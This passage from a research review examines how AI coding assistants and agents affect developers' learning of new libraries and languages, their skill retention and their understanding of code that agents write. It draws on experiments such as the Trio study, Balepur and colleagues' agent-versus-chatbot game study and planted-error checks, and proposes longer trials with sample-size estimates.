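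The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on code reading. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical participant with AI ran into one. The group without AI also ran into more errors involving the way Trio runs functions. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned to debug by resolving these errors themselves. They did not preregister the comparison of question types, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. If the difference is real, AI most weakens debugging, the skill developers need when an agent's code fails.

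More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior". The people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result seems to apply to experienced developers learning something new as well as to beginners.

The size of the effect is much less certain. With 26 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.78 standard deviations or more. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with an effect of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, or a gap of 4 to 27 percentage points.

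### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group's members into six patterns of AI use.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 22 min | 35% |
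| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | Took the code, then asked questions about it | 24 min | 86% |

People still learned when they used the assistant for conceptual inquiry, hybrid code-explanation or generation-then-comprehension. Those who used it in the first two ways scored about as well as people who had no AI. Those who used generation-then-comprehension scored clearly higher, but there were only two of them.

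Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns don't show that asking for explanations causes learning. Someone who finds the task confusing is more likely to ask for repeated fixes, and would probably have done badly on the quiz anyway. A more curious person may ask more questions and remember more. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thinking about the code.

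Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. Some participants spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording a question. That effort may have taught them something, and using an agent requires less of it. An agent also fixes most of the errors that a person would otherwise see. Suppose a Python developer asks an agent to rewrite the billing program in Rust, a language in which each piece of data has one owner at a time. The agent passes an invoice to one function and then tries to use it again, so the compiler rejects the code. The agent reads the error and fixes it by copying the invoice, and the developer may never learn the ownership rule, which they would have had to work out if they were writing the code by hand.

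*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It compared 54 students and found that those who built a website with an agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot. But an agent can also explain the ownership rule if somebody asks, and nobody has yet repeated the Trio experiment with an agent.

### Other evidence from learners

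Two years earlier, Jošt and colleagues (2024) had run a longer study, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education*, with 32 second-year students in Slovenia who were learning React, a library for building interactive web pages. For nine weeks the students could use any AI tool on four assignments. In the tenth week they had two hours to build an application for tracking television shows, with documentation and web search but no AI. After receiving their grades, the students rated how often they had used AI for different purposes.

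| Use of AI during the course | Rank correlation with the final grade | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Generating code | −0.305 | 0.045 |
| Debugging | −0.360 | 0.021 |
| Asking for explanations | −0.201 | 0.135 |
| Average of all three | −0.347 | 0.026 |

Students who used AI more to generate or debug code tended to get lower grades, while the link between grades and using AI for explanations was too weak to rule out chance. This contrast matches the patterns in the Trio experiment, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Jošt and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a harmful relationship. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving only debugging below the usual 0.05 threshold. With 32 students, the difference between the correlations for code and for explanations could also be due to chance. The researchers did not account for earlier grades,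 so weaker students may have used AI more because they needed more help.

Participants in the Trio experiment took the quiz minutes after the task, when people without AI might merely have had fresher memories. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives some reason to think the difference lasts. Its experiment compared 29 students who had ChatGPT with 26 who did not, testing them at the end of the session and again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT group remembered less at the end of the session (a standardised gap of 0.71), and the gap was the same size two days later. When separately asked to recall a line of their code, 24% of the ChatGPT group could not produce one at first and 41% could not two days later, compared with 4% of the other group both times.

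The time students spent may explain part of this. On one task, students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and students with AI for 5.9, so the group that remembered more had also spent longer with the material. Total time can't explain the Trio result, because both groups took about equally long, but the participants with AI spent less of that time writing code.

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) summarises a larger experiment by researchers at the Technical University of Munich. They gave 275 students a programming exercise to do with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris that offered hints but no full solutions, or with ordinary web resources only. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but the three groups did not differ significantly in conceptual understanding or code comprehension.

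The Munich experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one for Trio if its groups were roughly equal in size and its test of understanding was as sensitive as the Trio test. So the harm is probably smaller than it appeared in the Trio experiment, or it depends on the task. AI may reduce understanding more when nearly everything in the task is new to people, but this has not been tested.

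### Agents and unfamiliar languages

Very few studies look at people who use agents to work in a programming language they don't know. There seems to be no published randomised experiment that measures how much of the language they learn.

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, come closest to answering this question, but they measured what developers produced rather than what they learned. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub over 28 months and dated each one's first use of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as a co-author. Developers had previously averaged 0.9 languages a month. In the month of that first commit, they worked in 2.5 more languages than would otherwise have been expected. The increase included 1.2 languages that were new to the developer's recorded history, roughly four times the usual rate. Developers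 who had worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range.

When Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that named Claude, about two-thirds of the increase in languages remained. This does not establish that developers had learned enough to continue on their own, because a commit without Claude's name can still contain code from a chatbot, and a person can change a line in a Rust file without being able to write Rust. The timing is also hard to interpret, because a developer who has just decided to start a Rust project may install Claude Code for that reason. Quispe and Xu treat their results as associations and explicitly do not claim that a Python developer learns to write Rust unaided.

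Engineers who have AI write their code give mixed accounts of what they learn. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Those surveyed estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, and many described doing tasks outside their own field. One engineer who normally works on servers used Claude to build a complex user interface. It impressed the company's designers, and the engineer told them that Claude had done it and "I just prompted it."

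Some of the staff thought they were learning faster because they could try more ideas. Others missed what they used to pick up by accident. One said that people who track down a difficult bug themselves read a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant but teaches them how the system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and so can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

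These impressions come from employees of the company that makes the agent, who knew their answers were not anonymous. Keen users may also have been more likely to reply. Still, people may judge their learning better than their speed, which developers in METR's 2025 trial got badly wrong. In the Trio experiment, the people without AI reported learning more and also scored higher on the quiz. Some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or had gaps in their understanding.

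Few surveys follow the same engineers over time. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned 95 professionals in October 2024 and again six months later. Most (82%) felt they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and their work shifted modestly from creating software towards checking it. The questionnaire also asked for opinions about skill development but did not measure skill, and the researchers have not reported those answers in this paper.

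### Skill loss among experienced developers

To measure whether developers lose skills, researchers would need to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of delegation. Nobody seems to have published such a test of experienced developers.

Many developers have described how AI affects their skills. One Anthropic engineer said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that the skills could come back if needed. A second said they had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts. Others sometimes solve a problem by hand to maintain their skills, even when they know that Claude could do it. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a collection of developers' online complaints about AI-generated code, one commenter worries that using AI well takes experience that people can get only by working without it. Bainbridge made much the same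 point about the plant operators who would replace those trained on manual control.

The largest set of measurements comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) traced 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise on programming puzzles and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. It inferred AI use from signs that a user was submitting AI-written answers, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer rapid corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed these signs more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

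Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, Yao found no significant loss. At one of these contests, teams whose members had recently begun to show more signs of AI use scored somewhat higher, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that qualification filters out people who let AI replace their practice and leaves those who use it to improve their practice. But his measure may also reflect practice on easy puzzles, which likewise leads users to solve more at the first attempt and improve slowly. Slower improvement is also not the same as losing a skill, and puzzle contests have little in common with work such as maintaining a billing system.

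There is evidence of actual skill loss in other professions. Yao cites research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. If developers' debugging skills declined similarly, firms would not notice while the agents worked well. But a developer can usually look things up and try again, while doctors have to spot a growth during the procedure.

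Two other experiments that Yao describes are less discouraging. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had used it in place of practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before getting it. These workers had seen good answers many times a day and given them to customers themselves, much as developers once typed in code they had found online.

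### Agents that teach

If people stop learning because agents do the work and explain little of it, agents could be made to explain more. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm Accenture propose six principles for systems that try to restore *incidental learning*, the knowledge that people pick up as a by-product of solving problems.

| Principle | What it requires |
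|---|---|
| Contextual | Teach about the code, choice or trade-off that the developer and agent have just dealt with |
| Grounded | Choose what to teach from the agent's stated reasoning, including options it rejected and points where it was unsure |
| Ambient | Put lessons in the developer's normal workspace, to open when convenient, without interrupting |
| Selective | Stay silent unless there is something worth learning |
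| Adaptive | Fit the lesson to what this developer already knows |
| Closed-loop | Check whether the developer has learned it, and use the answer to plan later lessons |

They built a prototype, SHIELD, that runs alongside Claude Code in a common code editor. In their example, a developer asks the agent to repair a program that receives payment notices from another company. When a notice fails, the program retries at fixed intervals. The agent makes each wait longer than the last, with a small random variation. This prevents thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment after a server fails.

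SHIELD instructs the coding agent to record what it changed and why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. A second agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 like the rest of SHIELD, identifies the ideas involved and compares them with a map of what the developer already knows. SHIELD can build the first version of this map from code she wrote by hand. The second agent also considers how complex and new each idea is, and how useful it would be elsewhere. If an idea passes, SHIELD queues a question for the developer to answer whenever she likes. In the example, the question is about the main insight behind the new waiting times. Her answer shows partial understanding, so SHIELD writes a short lesson, asks a follow-up question and updates the map.

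Mehra and colleagues have shown the prototype to coworkers, who liked it, but have not tested whether anyone learns from it. The user studies they plan will have to establish whether people open the queue at all, since the design deliberately lets them ignore it. The lessons also depend on the agent's own account of its reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong. SHIELD teaches after the agent has solved the problem, whereas Shen and Tamkin think people learned mostly by fixing errors themselves. The best support for teaching afterwards comes from the two people in the Trio experiment who took the code first, asked questions later and scored 86%.

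Some commercial tools have learning modes. Claude Code's Explanatory mode adds notes on the agent's choices, and its Learning mode also leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. ChatGPT's Study Mode uses questions to lead users towards an answer. Anthropic mentions these modes in its summary of the Trio experiment, but the experiment did not test them. There seems to be no published trial of any of them with working developers.

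Tests of similar designs have had mixed results. In the Munich experiment, students with the hint-only tutor were more motivated but understood no more than those with ChatGPT. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao also describes, ordinary access to ChatGPT raised students' grades by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on an exam without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

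The largest benefit in programming appears in a study by Sankaranarayanan (2026), which *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises. Participants who used AI freely and those who used it with support meant to keep them thinking built their programs equally quickly. When they later had to maintain the code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the supported group. This suggests that teaching during the work can help a great deal without slowing people down, though more than a third of the supported group still failed.

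### When an assistant should teach

A developer with a deadline may not want a lesson, and an assistant that insists on giving one would soon lose its users. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It gives the example of someone who asks for help with a program and may not want to learn to code, though some people do. Claude should also consider whether dependence would be against the person's long-term interest.

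OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, from 2024, includes an example in which a company sets up the assistant as a mathematics tutor and tells it to give hints instead of full answers. If a student tells the tutor to ignore this and solve the problem, it should keep guiding the student. In this example, the company that builds the product decides whether the assistant teaches.

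Neither approach settles the matter for a developer at work. Her prompt for a Rust version of the billing program doesn't show whether she will have to maintain it for years. Several people in the AI group of the Trio experiment later wished they had paid more attention to the library, so what people ask for under time pressure can differ from what they endorse later. Her employer also has a stake, because it will need someone who can repair the program. The guidance a firm's agents read at the start of each task could list the languages and systems the firm wants its staff to learn.

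### A study that would settle the question

Most of the experiments on programming lasted a single session, tested people within minutes or days and used chat assistants. A better study would follow professional developers for a year after their employers adopt a language that they don't know, such as Rust. It would randomly assign them to one of three conditions:

- an agent that they can use as they like;
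- the same agent with a teaching system such as SHIELD or a learning mode;
- a chat assistant that explains the language but never writes code for the task.

A group with no AI would make the comparison cleaner, but METR's second trial showed that many developers will no longer agree to work without it.

The researchers would test everyone at the start, after one month, after six months and at the end. In each test, developers would repair and extend an unfamiliar Rust program without AI. They must be supervised, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Developers would also review an agent's code with planted faults, since many of them will need Rust mainly for reviewing code. Finally, a test in the language they knew best before the study would show whether experienced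 developers lose skills they already had.

A useful study should be able to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the one for Trio. For an 80% chance of doing so, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175.

Colleagues teach one another, so it would be safer to assign whole teams to each group rather than individuals. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, the study would need 1.4 times as many participants, or about 245 per group and 735 in total before anyone drops out. Several large employers would have to take part.

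If the developers with an unrestricted agent did as well as the others after a year, Bainbridge's worry would not apply to learning a language at work. If they did worse alone but caught just as many faults in the agent's code, firms could accept the loss as long as agents remained available and reliable. If they also missed more faults, delegation would be weakening developers' ability to check the agent's work. Comparing them with the group that used the teaching system would then show whether better agents can prevent this.

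## Whether people understand the code an agent wrote for them

A developer who knows Rust well could still struggle to understand the Rust version of the billing program that an agent wrote for her last week. She can know the language without knowing which file holds the old tax rates or what will break if she moves them. People who write a program by hand mostly learn such facts while writing it.

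Researchers assumed that programmers understood the code they wrote, so they rarely tested it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that had measured how well people understood their own code. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, cite estimates that developers spend 52% to 70% of their time understanding existing code before they change it.

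### A game built with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build the same web page and randomly assigned each to use an agent or a chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no group working without AI. The agent edited the student's files, showed its changes for approval and summarised what it had done. The chatbot could not see the files and offered only generic snippets of a few lines, so its users had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

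The page was a game similar to noughts and crosses, on a five-by-five board. Students had 50 minutes to build it, and the researchers did not tell them what would follow. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this task.

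A language model wrote the questions to fit each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for errors.

| Type of question | Score with the agent | Score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

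People who used the agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions overall (p < 0.002). Their score on the question about equivalent snippets was close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could barely recognise their own program. But that question mostly tests memory, and people easily recognise a loop they typed themselves. Their difficulty in saying what a piece of code was for is more serious.

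The two groups scored about the same on questions about what a change to the program would do, which is what a developer about to make a change most needs to predict. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, although students got about a quarter of them wrong. They also suggest that working with an agent may still teach people how a website behaves. If so, the harm is narrower than the overall score implies.

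In the extension task, the agent's users met about 4 percentage points more of the requirements, a difference well within chance (p = 0.712). Balepur and colleagues split this small difference into three parts, each measured as a share of the requirements met:

0.038 = 0.177 (better first version) − 0.204 (weaker comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else)

The agent's users started from a better game, which mattered a great deal because a student whose first version could not detect a win was bound to fail the requirements about new ways to win. But they also understood their code less, and this lowered their scores slightly more (0.204) than the better start raised them (0.177). For two students whose first versions were equally accurate, the 0.177 drops out, leaving 0.065 − 0.204 = −0.139. The advantage then reverses, and the agent's user would be expected to do about 14 points worse.

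This calculation assumes that comprehension caused the difference in the extension task, but the researchers could randomly assign only the assistants, not comprehension. They adjusted for each student's score on an earlier web programming quiz, which would not capture everything that helps a person both remember code and extend it.

Of the 27 people who had the agent, 25 copied the task's requirements into a prompt at least once, and these copies made up 79% of all prompts. Those 25 people scored 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine people who at some point restated a requirement in terms of the code, for example by naming the page element to change, scored 74%. The six who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, so asking for explanations did not help here as it seemed to in the Trio experiment.

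Scores varied similarly with how people reviewed the changes. The six people who sometimes accepted edits automatically by sending the next prompt scored 62%. The seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file scored 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. The file-by-file group had also done better on the earlier quiz. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but the groups are small and overlap, so it is only a hint that careful review improves understanding.

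The students who thought they understood their code generally did, and those who used the agent rated their understanding lower. They still preferred the agent. One student who had used the chatbot asked why anyone should learn this "when the AI can build it out for you".

### Finding planted errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues used a *crossover* design, in which each participant works under every condition and so serves as their own comparison. Their 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each was given three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices by customer type and order size. They wrote one program by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third task.

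The experimenter then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the errors without running the code. They also searched for five errors in an unfamiliar program that solved the remaining task.

| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
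| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent checking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error, adjusted for task and person | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found errors that people recognised from memory | 59% | 34% | – |

People checked their handwritten code 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). The adjusted time per error was 22% lower, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 38% (p = 0.043), so the experiment barely establishes a difference.

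Participants were much more familiar with code they had written with the assistant than with code they had never seen. Judging by the adjusted times, prompting the assistant and fitting its answers together gave them about five-sixths of the advantage of writing the code by hand. That share might be much smaller with an agent. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers gave it the description of the grade task ten times, and its first answer was wrong each time. Participants had to work out what was wrong, which probably taught them something about the code.

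A stronger model would leave people less to correct. Oertel and colleagues point out that it might also produce code closer to what people expect, which would be easier to understand. Each task also asked for only a single *method*, a named block of code that a person can reread in a minute. Three participants who noticed little or no difference in understanding said they would expect a difference in larger programs.

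The assistant cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. If each check took an extra half-minute, a person would have to return to the code about 20 times before writing it by hand saved time overall. The missed errors may matter far more than the extra half-minutes. Participants did not use the time they had saved for more testing. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the work as done once the tests passed.

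How people used the AI mattered, as it did in the game experiment. Those who kept more of the assistant's lines, and those who copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, with and without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside the code editor. With Copilot, they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not change significantly (p = 0.59). However, everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the time they used it they had already spent half an hour in the program and taken one comprehension test. That practice should have raised their scores, and Copilot may have cancelled that gain. Compared with students who understood less, those who understood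 more went back 4.7 times as often to look at code they had just written.

In an experiment with 21 people, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But some participants, whom they call "AI-steered", did well only while they had AI and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had done to new tasks. The two larger of these four experiments found that AI reduced comprehension, and the other two found no improvement. All four tested people soon after the work. The advantage of writing code by hand may shrink after a few months, when people have forgotten the details of their own code too.

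### What cognitive debt means

Storey's term for missing understanding, *cognitive debt*, now has several meanings. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), which Storey co-wrote, defines it for both individuals and teams. The 22 participants in a focus group held by Van Heesch and colleagues (2026) described it as a risk to an organisation. These definitions lead to different diagnoses of the same billing program.

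| Who has the debt | Definition | In the billing program |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for one task (Oertel and colleagues) | Too little comprehension of the system to do that task | A developer can't correct the discount without studying the code again |
| A person or a team (Tavantzis and colleagues) | The accumulated gap between the understanding available and the understanding that current or future work requires | Nobody can safely add a second tax rate |
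| A team (Storey) | Erosion of the understanding that members share | Members no longer agree on why the program stores its totals |
| An organisation (van Heesch and colleagues) | The risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not fully understand | The firm answers for invoices that it can't explain |

Other researchers use the term for a decline in a person's thinking or skills. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), for example, applied it to people who wrote essays with ChatGPT and had weaker connections between brain regions. This meaning is closer to loss of skill than to a gap in someone's knowledge of one program.

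A team's debt consists of the facts that none of its members know, so it can be smaller than the sum of their individual debts. Suppose that changing the billing program safely requires knowing ten facts about it. One developer knows six of them and another knows five, including three that they both know. Their individual debts are four and five facts, but together they know 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, so the team's debt is only two. If the first developer leaves, the team's debt grows to five, even though the code hasn't changed.

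Under the definition that Tavantzis and colleagues use, the debt also depends on what people will later have to do with the program. A program that nobody will ever change, repair or explain has no debt, however little anyone understands it. If agents can do all the future work, people need to understand less and the debt shrinks. Measuring the debt therefore requires predicting what work people will still have to do.

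### How developers handle it

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles, online discussions and preprints published since early 2025. The writers describe debt that builds up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain the code. They recommend keeping changes small enough to review, recording the reasons for decisions, and requiring someone to show that they understand a change before it is merged. To detect existing debt, they suggest audits and measures of how reliably the software runs. Because the review covers only people who chose to discuss the problem, and does not count how many made each claim, it can't establish how common the debt is or whether these remedies work.

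Some teams knowingly put off understanding AI-generated code because it already works. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this postponed understanding as *comprehension debt*. The study draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations and a later survey of 80 others who do similar work. One interviewee knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt he had no choice except to keep going.

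Some of these teams give the bug back to the agent, ask it to find and fix the cause, and then run the existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. In the survey, 53.9% rated this as effective, the lowest figure among the 12 practices Lyu and colleagues asked about. One interviewee had a more radical idea, which was to keep the specifications, tests and other infrastructure and regenerate the code when needed. 67.1% rated that as effective. A firm that regenerated the billing program would have to write down the rule about old tax rates, or the next version might not follow it.

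Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment described more modest habits. Seven ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, six spend more time studying the code they get, and another six ask the AI to explain it. Eleven are more willing to delegate tasks that are simple, not critical or easy to check, and they often accept understanding less of the result. This is sensible if they can tell in advance which code will matter, but that can be hard to predict, since a small function for rounding prices can end up being used for every invoice a firm sends.

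### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

Developers could wait until they need to understand a piece of code, and then ask an agent to explain it. Let *c* be the cost of understanding the code when it is new, *C* the cost of working it out later, and *P* the probability that anyone will ever have to. On average, waiting is cheaper when

P × C < c.

Much code is never changed again, so *P* is often small. Agents also reduce *C*, since they can read a large program quickly and answer questions about it. On this view, developers who study every change as it arrives waste most of their effort.

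The formula leaves out the harm done when nobody notices that they need to understand the code. If the program applies this year's tax rate to last year's invoices, a developer who understands the code may spot the mistake as soon as she sees one wrong total. A colleague who doesn't may accept the total, and the firm will keep sending wrong invoices.

The later cost *C* can also be very high when nobody wrote down the reasons for a design. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that he has to ask the original developer why some code is the way it is, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams now set up their agents to stop and consult a person when the agents lack such knowledge, which works only while somebody still has it. Of those surveyed, 83.5% rated this practice as effective.

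The evidence on whether agents can maintain their own code so far consists mostly of people's accounts. The OpenAI team that left all coding to agents kept its product growing for five months. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees were less impressed. One said that an agent tends to add conditions to long functions rather than reorganise them, even when it wrote the functions itself. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants had repeatedly pasted error messages back to the AI without ever getting working code, though they may have been using weaker tools than today's.

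OpenAI's agents still need help with most of the company's longer research tasks, and whoever takes over has to understand the work well enough to continue it. But the agents' success rate has been rising fast, so this need may shrink. Experiments like Sankaranarayanan's, which take AI away for the maintenance stage, can't show how much understanding people will need, because a firm will normally still have its agents when something breaks.

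### Whether experts get more out of agents

In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming built better games than novices when using a chatbot, but with an agent the novices' games were just as accurate. The more knowledgeable students understood their code better in both groups, but this gave them no clear advantage when they had to extend a game the agent had written.

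This task was very poorly suited to showing the value of expertise, because the researchers had already written out every requirement. An expert working on the billing program would, among other things, ask whether the €10 is a discount or a voucher before anyone writes code. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that exceptional developers stand out by their "taste", meaning their sense of where to make a change and what kind of change would be good. He added that nobody knows how to measure it.

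Expertise helped people check code in the experiment with planted errors. Each extra point of self-rated programming ability, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37% less time per error. But each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time, so years of experience are a poor measure of ability.

Experience may not protect people from paying less attention, either. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, brain and eye measurements suggest that students were less mentally engaged when they programmed with AI. Undergraduates and graduate students showed the same pattern, but they differ by only a few years of study, so the comparison is weak evidence about senior engineers. The studies described here don't show how much better an expert would do than a novice on a large system when both have a good agent.

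### A map of the program

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve understanding with a map that stays on screen beside the conversation with the agent. A language model draws the map from the code, using at most about eight boxes, each for something the software does. A map of the billing program might have boxes for tax rates, totals and PDF output, joined by arrows with labels such as "feeds into".

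The boxes blink while the agent works on the code they represent, and those whose code it changed stay highlighted afterwards. Developers can open a box for more detail or use it to request a change. They can also type a question, such as why the program treats two equal payments as one, and get a numbered path through the relevant boxes.

Chou and colleagues gave eight developers an agent with the map and eight others the same agent without it. Each developer added three successive features to Python-Markdown, a library that turns lightly formatted text into web pages. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the 15 minutes allowed. The developers then answered questions about the features and could still read the project while answering.

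The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The researchers compared every map user with every person who had no map. The share of these pairs in which the map user scored higher, minus the share in which the map user scored lower, was +0.03 (Cliff's delta, with an interval from −0.49 to +0.53), so there is little evidence that the map improved overall comprehension.

The low scores in both groups are more striking than the difference between them. These developers had just built features that passed every test, yet they could answer only about a third of the questions, even with the code in front of them. The experiment had no group that worked without an agent, so the questions may have been hard. A language model marked all the answers, and no human checked its marking.

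The map may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on these questions. The map users earned 37 for knowing how components relate and 7 for knowing exactly where code is, while the other group earned 27 and 17. The map users also slowed down less, with later tasks taking a median of 0.4 minutes longer than their first, compared with 4.5 minutes longer for the other group. Chou and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory. If these findings hold up, a map could help developers plan changes, but they would still need another way to find the code.

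The eight people used the map mostly for viewing, and made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through the chat. All of them admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

### A study over months of maintenance

To find out whether understanding agent-written code is worth the effort, researchers would need to follow real systems for about nine months after agents write new parts of them. Companies would handle a randomly chosen half of these parts as usual. For the other half, one developer would have to answer questions about each change before it ships. All developers would keep their agents and could ask them for explanations at any time.

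The researchers would record how long each repair takes, how many new faults each change introduces, and how many hours people spend, including time spent answering questions. They would also test the developers' understanding every month, mainly by asking them to predict the effect of a change. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) provides one rubric for scoring how well people understand the process and another for how well they understand the solution. Using both could show whether someone who can follow an agent's work also understands the resulting code.

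After six months, half of the components under each rule would go to developers who have never seen them but have the same agents. If human understanding matters, the original developers should make better changes than the newcomers, especially where they had to answer questions about the code. If the newcomers did just as well, it would mean that agents can recover what they need from the code and its documents, and that Naur's warning about losing a program's original team no longer applies. If the questions prevented faults but took more hours than they saved, firms could reserve them for code where a fault would be expensive.

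Repair times vary widely, so the study would have to be large. If their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference would require about 315 repairs under each rule. Repairs to the same component also tend to take similar amounts of time. With ten repairs per component and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 600 repairs, or 60 components, under each rule. Both halves of the study would have to run at the same time and on the same model versions, because the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had seen a provider's update change an agent's behaviour when their own team had changed nothing.

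## Whether agents can be left to design a system

A developer who understands every line of the billing program still has to decide how to build its next part, or let an agent decide. A *design decision* is a choice about a system's components, data or interfaces that other code will depend on. One calculation is enough to check whether the invoice function returns €108, but a poor design decision can go unnoticed for a year, until the firm wants something the design makes difficult.

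### One decision and what it commits a firm to

Suppose the firm wants customers to log in on a website and see their invoices. A browser sends each request separately, so the server needs a record, called *session data*, that the customer has logged in. A developer who asks an agent to "add customer login" hasn't said where to keep the session data, so the agent will choose.

| Where the session data goes | What the firm gains now | What it commits the firm to |
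|---|---|---|
| The server's memory | Very fast, with no other system to run | Every restart logs customers out, and a second server won't recognise people who logged in on the first |
| A database | Sessions survive restarts, and any server can read them | Most requests need a database lookup, and customers can't use the site when the database is down |
| A signed token in the customer's browser | The servers store nothing | The firm can't cancel a stolen login before it expires, unless it keeps a list of cancelled tokens and so has to store data after all |

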